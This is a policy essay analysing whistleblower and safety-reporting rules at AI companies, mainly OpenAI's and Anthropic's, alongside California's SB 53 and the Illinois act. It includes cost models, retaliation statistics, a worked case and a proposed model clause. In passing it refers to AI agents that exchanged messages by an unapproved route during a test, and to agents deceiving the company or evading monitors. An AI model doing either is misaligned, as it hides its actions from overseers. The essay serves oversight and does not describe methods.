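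OpenAI's policy leaves this problem partly unsolved. For Misconduct, OpenAI promises a process that is fair to both complainants and subjects, with a check for conflicts of interest before it assigns the case. Its description of how it reviews AI Safety Concerns includes neither. The omission may be deliberate, since that review is not meant to find anyone at fault. But if a report describes one manager's decision in detail, her colleagues will know who it is about, and she should be able to give her side.

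A person named in a report could suffer, as the staff on call on 27 June might have. It is clear from OpenAI's timeline now that they should have stopped the test, but at the time they had to decide, apparently without a written trigger for stopping it, about behaviour that the company had no proper category for. Investigators looking for culprits might have blamed them and missed the lack of a procedure.

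Most reports of loss-of-control concerns don't need to name anyone. "Agents are exchanging messages through Artifactory" would have been a complete and useful report. The nuclear regulator already asks staff to leave names out of differing opinions, and an AI company could do the same. A concern about a particular person's conduct, such as an order to hide a result, belongs with allegations of misconduct and should come with that process's protections. This leaves fewer cases in which someone has to answer for a danger she did not create, though some risk of unfairness remains.

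### What would the reviews cost?

Suppose that a wide scope brings in 100 safety reports a year. Reviewers spend 40 hours on each, and an hour of their time costs $200. The reviews then cost 100 × 40 × $200, or $800,000. If one of the 100 reports is a real warning and a review recognises a real warning half the time, the company catches one every two years on average and pays $1.6 million for it. The reviews break even if catching a real warning is worth at least that much. In general:

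Cost per warning caught = (hours per report × cost per hour) ÷ (share of reports that are real × share of real warnings recognised)

These numbers are illustrative, because no company has published the data needed to estimate them. The share of reports that are real is the least certain and matters a great deal:

| Real warnings among reports | Cost per real warning caught |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1.6 million |
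| 1 in 1,000 | $16 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $160 million |

California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in damage. If one report in 100 is real, the reviews pay for themselves when catching a real warning reduces the chance of a billion-dollar accident by 0.16 percentage points. If one in 10,000 is real, the reduction would have to be 16 points. That is a large effect for one warning, but conceivable if the company would otherwise let a dangerous model run. Sceptics about volume are therefore right that the reviews would be a bad investment if too few warnings were real, but the rate would have to be very low unless the accidents at stake are much smaller than a billion dollars.

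The calculation also assumes that someone acts on every warning a reviewer recognises. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders understood much of what the agents were doing, but the test continued. If a company acts on only one in five of the warnings it recognises, every figure in the table becomes five times larger.

AIWI partly answered the worry about a flood of reports in its comments on the California draft, where it estimated that only hundreds or perhaps low thousands of people would be in a relevant position to report. That estimate covered reports to the government under a threshold of 100 casualties. A company that accepts every safety concern would hear from more kinds of staff, but the number of possible reporters would still be limited. If 2,000 people each filed one report a year, the reviews would cost $16 million a year, which a large frontier company could afford.

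Those 2,000 reports would also take 80,000 hours to review, or a year's work for about 40 people. This is a more serious problem than the money, because few people can judge whether a new model is evading its monitors, and those who can are probably needed to test it. Even 100 reports would occupy about two reviewers for a year. If the reviewers would otherwise have found dangers themselves, $200 an hour greatly understates the value of their time. At $1,000 an hour, the first row of the table rises to $8 million, and a company with very few experts could make itself less safe by reviewing every report thoroughly.

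Quick screening would reduce the burden. Suppose someone spends two hours on each of the 100 reports and forwards 20 for a full review. The total cost falls to $200,000. If the screener forwards four out of five real warnings, the cost per warning caught falls from $1.6 million to $500,000.

But screening also misses some real warnings. In this example, reviewing every report in full gives a 50% chance each year of catching a real warning, and screening lowers this to 40%. Screening saves the company $600,000 a year but catches 0.1 fewer real warnings on average, so the company should review everything if catching one is worth more than $6 million. People worried about loss of control have far greater damage in mind. On these assumptions, screening is sensible mainly where experts are scarce, and screeners should pass on anything that hints at a severe danger.

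The model leaves out several other effects:

- **False alarms:** a launch that slips by a week because of a mistaken report could easily cost more than a year of reviews.
- **Extra reports only:** a wider scope may add weaker reports than those the company already receives, so the average rate of real warnings would overstate the benefit. Some of the "extra" reports would also have arrived anyway, dressed up as allegations of a violation.
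- **Related reports:** ten employees may describe the same incident, which takes less work than ten separate reviews and gives better evidence.
- **Patterns:** a report that proves nothing by itself may help reviewers to recognise a later one.

A company's lawyers might also object that making these concerns reportable increases legal exposure. Marcus (2026) predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that if anyone sues OpenAI over its agents, the news of the ignored warnings will be "Exhibit One". A formal channel creates more records of such warnings. AIWI sees some benefit in a paper trail that shows when a company ignored a risk, though it doubts that this would matter much without wider regulation. A narrow policy would not have protected OpenAI, because the employees had sent their warnings by email.

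### Does a wide policy lead staff into danger?

Perhaps the most troubling objection is that a broad policy could hurt the people who use it. It invites an employee to report a danger that breaks no rule and promises that nobody will punish her. If the company punishes her anyway, the law may not protect her report, and she may be unable to enforce the promise. She might have been safer saying nothing, or at least talking to a lawyer first.

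To support this worry, AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues on federal whistleblower laws, in which people who had reported internally made up more than 90% of the corporate retaliation cases. In its response to Anthropic's policy, AIWI gives a similar figure of 95% for retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. AIWI infers that raising a concern internally may increase the risk of retaliation.

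The 90% figure alone doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier. Most whistleblowers report internally first, so most victims of retaliation would be internal reporters even if both routes were equally risky. AIWI itself notes that in 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021, the whistleblower had reported internally first. The table shows how much the inference depends on the share of whistleblowers who do so. A value of 1 means that reporting internally is no riskier than reporting externally first.

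| Share of all whistleblowers who report internally first | Relative risk if they make up 90% of retaliation cases | Relative risk if they make up 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If 75% of whistleblowers report internally, internal reporters would face three to six times the risk that others do. But successful SEC cases are a poor guide to whistleblowers in general, because they leave out the people, probably many, who reported a problem to a manager and never went to the SEC. Including them would raise the share who report internally and lower the relative risk. If 90% of all whistleblowers report internally, the 90% figure is no sign of extra danger.

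The figures also don't show which report led to the retaliation. Someone may report internally, get no response, go to a regulator and then lose her job. She would count as having reported internally first, even though the outside report provoked the company. Neither percentage measures how likely retaliation is, because both cover only people who suffered it.

Internal reporting is still plausibly riskier. An employer can't easily punish someone for a confidential tip to a regulator if it doesn't know about the tip, while a manager who receives a complaint usually knows who made it. Legal protection for internal reports can also be weaker. AIWI points to the Supreme Court's Digital Realty ruling, under which the retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on financial regulation, don't protect people who report only internally. The National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit, generally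 advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially where company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest.

That advice suits financial fraud better than loss of control. An employee who knows of fraud can report it to a regulator with the power to punish it, and the law protects her when she does. An employee worried about a model may have no such alternative. To be protected in California, she has to be a covered employee, and her warning has to meet the same demanding test for catastrophic danger whether she takes it to her manager or to the attorney general. The attorney general may also have no power to act if the company has broken no law.

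A policy that covers only rule-breaking would not make an employee safer if she raised a loss-of-control concern anyway. Many employees will tell their manager about a worrying result whatever the policy covers, because discussing results is part of their job. Under the narrow policy, they would do so without even a promise against retaliation. A wider policy adds risk only for employees who would otherwise have kept quiet and who trust that promise too much.

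The company can reduce that risk by telling employees how far the promise is enforceable. AIWI criticises OpenAI's policy for not disclosing that some of its commitments against retaliation may be voluntary. An employee who knew this could still report, but she might consult a lawyer first, use the anonymous line or leave out details that identify her. Some employees would probably not report at all, and the company would lose their warnings. It could receive some of those warnings if it made the promise enforceable.

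## How can a policy define a wide scope clearly?

It is easier for a company to promise to hear every safety concern than to write a policy that lets employees work out, without a lawyer, whether a concern is covered, what will happen to it and what they risk by raising it.

In its scoring criteria, the Future of Life Institute favours broad categories that keep "a high degree of clarity of what is in and out of scope". Breadth and clarity conflict less than they seem to, because a vague boundary does the most harm when an employee who misjudges it loses her protection. If the boundary only decides which team reads her report, a mistake does her little harm. The harm a drafting technique can do therefore depends on whether the company uses it to decide which reports it accepts, which it examines or whom it protects.

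### Definitions and examples

OpenAI defines an AI Safety Concern in general terms, by the harm that could result, and adds seven examples. The general definition can cover a danger that nobody foresaw, and the examples reassure a reader who is unsure whether "risk of harm" includes her case.

Examples can also narrow a definition. OpenAI's 2024 list was open-ended in theory, but an engineer puzzled by a model's behaviour could reasonably have concluded from its examples of wrongdoing that it didn't cover her concern. It therefore helps to choose examples from the edge of a category, such as behaviour that nobody can explain. Staff already know they can report a model that helps to build a bioweapon. Examples of what is out of scope, like those in NASA's training slides on dissent, are useful too.

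The European appendix to OpenAI's policy protects good-faith reports by staff in the EU of potential breaches of EU law, even if it is uncertain how to interpret or apply that law. A company could extend this protection to reports about its safety frameworks and to all its staff. An evaluator could then report missing safeguards without first settling what a row in a table means, which OpenAI and its critics could not agree on for GPT-5.3-Codex. This would add little work, because whoever receives the report has to interpret the clause anyway.

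An open definition also brings in reports that belong elsewhere, such as complaints about product quality. SB 53's closed list of dangerous conduct avoids this, but it leaves out whatever the legislators did not think of, and Ganz and Koch advise lawmakers against such lists. A misplaced report usually takes a company a few minutes to handle, while an employee's decision not to report could do much more harm, and the company would never know that the employee had held back.

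### Thresholds of belief and danger

Policies and laws differ in how sure an employee must be when she reports a concern and, probably more importantly, in what she must be sure of.

| Text | Strength of belief | What the employee must believe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Reasonable | An AI Safety Concern needs more attention |
| SB 53, internal channel | Good faith | Her information indicates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
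| SB 53, retaliation | Reasonable cause | Her information discloses such a danger |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Good faith | The employer's activity, policy or practice poses a substantial and specific danger |

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model's odd behaviour is an early sign of something serious. She reasonably believes that someone should look into it, so she meets OpenAI's test. But she thinks the behaviour probably isn't dangerous, so she may fail the Illinois test, even though "good faith" sounds more lenient than "reasonable". A lawyer could reply that a 5% chance of a disaster is itself a danger, but an engineer reading the statute on her own might not see it that way.

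Commentators disagree somewhat about how strong the belief should be. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* reports that Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, thinks a good-faith standard would make protection simpler. In its comments on a draft of SB 53, AIWI also wanted to go beyond reasonable cause and protect honest reports even if the risk later turned out to be below the threshold. Ganz and Koch settle for reasonable belief, judged by what a person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. This helps a junior engineer, but it could hurt a senior one who "should have known better".

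Good faith seems the better choice for a company policy, because an employee can't know in advance what an investigator will find reasonable. A few people with sincere but unreasonable worries would also be protected, but the company could still close their reports. The policy should still define the term. According to the National Law Review, Illinois courts had not yet defined "good faith belief", though an honest belief may be enough.

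Covering only concerns above a certain level of danger reduces the number of reports, but AIWI warned that a high threshold leads people not to flag potential catastrophes. An employee would have to establish how dangerous a problem is before she could ask anyone to investigate it. Severity is more useful for deciding how quickly the company should respond than for deciding what employees can report.

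### Discussion first, and mere disagreement

OpenAI encourages staff to discuss safety concerns with colleagues before escalating them, but does not require it. A strict requirement would filter out many misunderstandings. It would also leave anonymous reporters with almost no protection, since a manager who had just heard a concern could guess who reported it. Employees may also have to raise the concern with someone who has a reason to delay it.

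It can also be unclear when discussion has failed. If a team lead puts off a concern until after the launch, the discussion is still formally open, but the delay has the same effect on the launch as a refusal. A company that requires discussion first should therefore say when that requirement ends, for example after a refusal, a week without an answer, or a postponement past the decision in question.

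A policy that tells employees to raise concerns with their manager first also has to protect them when they do. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting reports to anyone the employee honestly believes can fix the problem. Otherwise, an employee who follows the company's advice could have less protection than one who goes straight to the hotline.

OpenAI asks staff to reflect on whether a decision was well reasoned and properly debated. This works as advice but would work badly as a rule for excluding concerns, because an employee may not have been at the meeting and often disputes the reasoning itself. It would be easier to exclude repetition, as the nuclear regulator does. The company could close a concern if the decision-makers had already answered the same point in writing and the employee had nothing new to add, which a reviewer can check in the file. This could make a wrong answer permanent,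 so the employee needs some way to appeal.

### Separate tracks for misconduct and safety concerns

OpenAI's two tracks differ in more than their names:

| | Misconduct | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did someone break the law or a policy? | Are the right people deciding, with sufficient information? |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The Compliance team, with relevant experts |
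| Timing | Acknowledgement within 2 business days as a target, and normally an update within 30 days | Notice when the review ends, with no stated deadline |
| Possible results | A finding, discipline or changes to procedures | Closure as a properly made decision, or escalation |
| Afterwards | For some concerns, a possible check for retaliation after 30–45 days | No check mentioned |

At OpenAI, concerns can be escalated to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI notes that OpenAI does not say whether the experts who help with a review are internal or external. If they are internal, they may include the people who made the decision.

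Anthropic's published policy has only one track, for suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). An informal conversation can come first, but an investigation starts only after someone files a report. AIWI credits Anthropic as the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own reporting system.

The informal stage lets an employee find out whether a clause applies without accusing anyone, and lets her decide what happens next. But if she doesn't file, the company may do nothing with what she said. OpenAI tells its managers to escalate issues promptly through the reporting channels, so telling a manager there should lead to action even if the employee would prefer to wait. OpenAI's rule seems better for a possible loss of control over an AI system, because the information matters more than who files the form.

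OpenAI defends its safety track on the grounds that these questions need judgement. It warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction, because people can disagree in good faith. A compliance officer who ruled that a model was dangerous would be claiming a certainty that the company's best researchers may not have.

Critics object that a review without a formal finding is easy to close and hard to challenge. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy about an appeal, or about a direct route to the board committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. The problem extends beyond safety concerns and to other companies. The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index gave all eight companies zero for a formal right to appeal to an independent body or board committee.

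The defence explains why OpenAI does not decide who was right about the model, but not why the employee gets no written reasons or appeal. A reviewer can record which facts the decision-makers had, what they decided and what evidence would change their minds, without judging the risk. The nuclear regulator gives its staff a reasoned decision and an appeal on questions that also need judgement. An appeal at an AI company could be limited to whether the reviewers had answered the concern and had all the relevant facts.

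A policy with two tracks also needs a rule for reports that fit both. A skipped test may be a framework violation, a sign of danger or the result of pressure from a manager, and the employee may not know which. She should be able to describe what she saw, and the company should then assign the report to one track or both.

### One case under five texts

Suppose an engineer who maintains test environments sees agents exchanging messages by a route nobody approved. The agents have caused no harm, and no written rule mentions the behaviour. She tells her team lead, who decides to wait until after a launch in three weeks to look into it. The example assumes she works in California for a large frontier developer, except where the Illinois test is applied.

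Under OpenAI's policy, the company would accept the engineer's report, since the policy's examples include weak monitoring and new capabilities. Compliance would have to review it, but could close the case if it thought the team lead was the right person to decide and knew enough to do so. The engineer could ask whether a team lead has the authority to accept this risk for the whole company. She might also argue that the lead broke OpenAI's policy by not escalating promptly. That would be an allegation of Misconduct and could lead to a formal investigation, though it seems a harsh way to describe a scheduling decision.

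OpenAI promises not to retaliate, but AIWI doubts that staff could enforce this promise beyond what the law already provides.

**Anthropic's RSP policy** covers the engineer's report only if she suspects a breach of the RSP. She might, for example, if the messages show that a Risk Report misdescribed the company's monitoring. She could ask informally. If no clause applies, she would have to rely on Anthropic's internal policies, which the company says cover such concerns. Anthropic treats internal reports of RSP noncompliance as legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI could not tell on what legal basis.

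SB 53 opens its internal channel to covered employees, and an engineer who maintains test environments may or may not be one. This might not matter at OpenAI, because AIWI notes that the company does not restrict who may use its anonymous line for such reports. The engineer must also honestly believe that her information indicates a danger from a catastrophic risk, so merely finding the messages strange is not enough. If she meets this test, the company owes her monthly updates on its "investigation". AIWI could not find that commitment in OpenAI's policy.

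Telling the team lead could count as a protected disclosure under SB 53, because the lead has authority over her. But she would need reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger, and a few unexplained messages probably don't provide it. If she did qualify, the law would protect her from retaliation much more strongly than a company's promise would. Under the text on FindLaw, she would have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

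The postponement could also lead the company to break the law. If the agents were deceiving the company seriously enough for this to count as a critical safety incident, the 15-day reporting deadline would pass before the launch, and any employee could report a missed deadline as a breach of law. But nothing in the case so far shows deception.

Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 174/15* protects an engineer in Illinois as soon as she tells her supervisor about a company practice that she honestly believes poses a substantial and specific danger. It also protects an employee who only threatens to disclose. The engineer doesn't have to be a covered employee or estimate casualties, but a court might not consider the danger specific enough. The section doesn't require the company to examine anything.

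The state's new AI law, SB 315, could eventually help her in another way. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, safety frameworks must address risks from the internal use of frontier models, so a company's framework might include a rule that covers the agents' messages.

| Text | Does it accept her report? | Must the company examine it? | Does it protect her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Yes | Yes, by a review but no formal investigation | Yes, by a promise; enforceability uncertain |
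| Anthropic's RSP policy | Uncertain; only as a suspected RSP breach | Yes, if she files it as one | Uncertain without a suspected breach; legal basis also unclear |
| SB 53, internal channel | Uncertain; depends on her job and her belief | Yes, by implication, if she qualifies | Not through the channel rule alone |
| SB 53, retaliation protection | Not a channel, but covers telling her lead | No | Probably not on these facts |
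| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Not a channel, but covers telling her lead | No | Possibly, if she honestly believes the danger is substantial and specific |

Only OpenAI's policy clearly accepts her report and requires someone to look at it, but the protection it offers is just the company's promise. The two state laws offer enforceable protection, though she can't be sure it applies to her on these facts.

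She also runs a risk unrelated to the subject of her report. To prove what she saw, she might copy the agents' messages, which could contain restricted data, and OpenAI lists mishandling such data as Misconduct. Its dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how the handling of information can become the main dispute. In a statement reproduced by the Financial Express, OpenAI says it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, relays one researcher's account that she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported this within minutes. OpenAI says its investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. A broad list of reportable subjects can't settle such a dispute, but a policy can at least specify what evidence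 a reporter may use.

### A model clause

The following clause covers all five categories in the Future of Life Institute's survey:

> 1. You may report any of the following at any time, anonymously if you wish: (a) a breach of law or company policy; (b) a failure to follow any of our safety frameworks, even if you are unsure what the framework requires; (c) any other sign that an AI system, or the way we build, test, monitor or release it, could cause serious harm, including unexplained behaviour that has harmed nobody; (d) pressure to avoid, omit, alter, conceal or destroy a safety test, finding or warning so that decision-makers do not get an accurate account; (e) a misleading statement about our AI systems or safety work to regulators, evaluators or the public.
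> 2. You need only honestly believe that someone should look into the matter. You do not have to name a rule, prove a danger or estimate its size.
> 3. We investigate reports under (a), (b), (d) and (e). For (c), reviewers who took no part in the decision check whether the right people have the facts and whether we need a further test or precaution. They finish within 10 working days, or sooner if a launch is near.
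> 4. We give you written reasons, and you may appeal once to a board committee. We may close a concern that decision-makers have already answered in writing, unless you have new information.
> 5. We will not punish you for an honest report, for telling your manager first, or for giving our reviewers relevant material that you were allowed to see. This promise is part of your employment contract.

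Paragraph 1 puts all five categories in a single list so that an employee doesn't have to work out which policy applies, as she might have to at Anthropic. But safety warnings then arrive alongside complaints about expenses and harassment, which will probably outnumber them. Compliance staff would need enough technical training to recognise a safety warning that looks dull.

Item (b) covers every safety framework, voluntary or legally required, and employees don't have to interpret an unclear one correctly. The policy still gives the company some reason to write vague frameworks, but less than a policy limited to violations would, because staff could report the underlying danger under item (c).

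**Serious harm.** Item (c) is narrower than OpenAI's definition, which has no severity threshold, but it avoids SB 53's numerical thresholds. Two employees may read "serious" differently. Paragraph 2 makes this mostly harmless, because an employee who honestly thinks the matter needs attention keeps her protection even if the company decides the harm would be minor.

Item (d), on pressure, requires an act that affects the evidence, so losing an argument about priorities isn't enough to support a report. It will also miss a manager who only rewards reassuring results. Item (e), on misleading statements, includes those that are literally true, and communications staff could fairly complain that most advertising would qualify. Limiting the item to statements about AI systems and safety work helps a little, but investigators will still have to disregard many statements that are merely enthusiastic.

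**Honest belief.** Paragraph 2 is deliberately easy to satisfy. Someone could send repeated sincere but hopeless reports, each about a different model, and the rule on repetition would not stop them. The company could close these reports quickly, but it would have to tolerate some nuisance to hear from people who are unsure.

The review in paragraph 3 keeps OpenAI's sensible question about decision-makers and adds one about further tests and precautions. In the engineer's case, a review of 10 working days would end about a week before the launch. Finding reviewers is difficult. The Future of Life Institute wants investigators who are independent of the departments involved and have expertise in AI safety, and a small company may have nobody who meets both conditions. It could use outside experts under a confidentiality agreement, but arranging this for the first report would be slow.

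A board committee hearing an appeal may know less about the model than the original reviewers. It should therefore check only whether they had the relevant facts and answered the concern, and send the case back if they did not. An employee would lose her appeal if her only objection was that the reviewers understood everything and still reached the wrong conclusion.

**Evidence.** Paragraph 5 would let the engineer attach the agents' messages to her report. It covers only material she was allowed to see, because a wider permission could encourage staff to search restricted files for proof. But an employee who opened a document by accident could not be sure the clause protected her.

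**The contract.** Companies are most likely to resist the last sentence. It would limit their freedom to dismiss staff at will, and an employee who expected to lose her job could file a report first and then claim retaliation. Courts already handle this problem under SB 53, which lets a company prove that it had independent reasons for its action, and the contract could use the same test. Without that sentence, the policy would still accept almost any concern, but an employee whose concern falls outside the statutes would have only the company's assurance that she could raise it safely.
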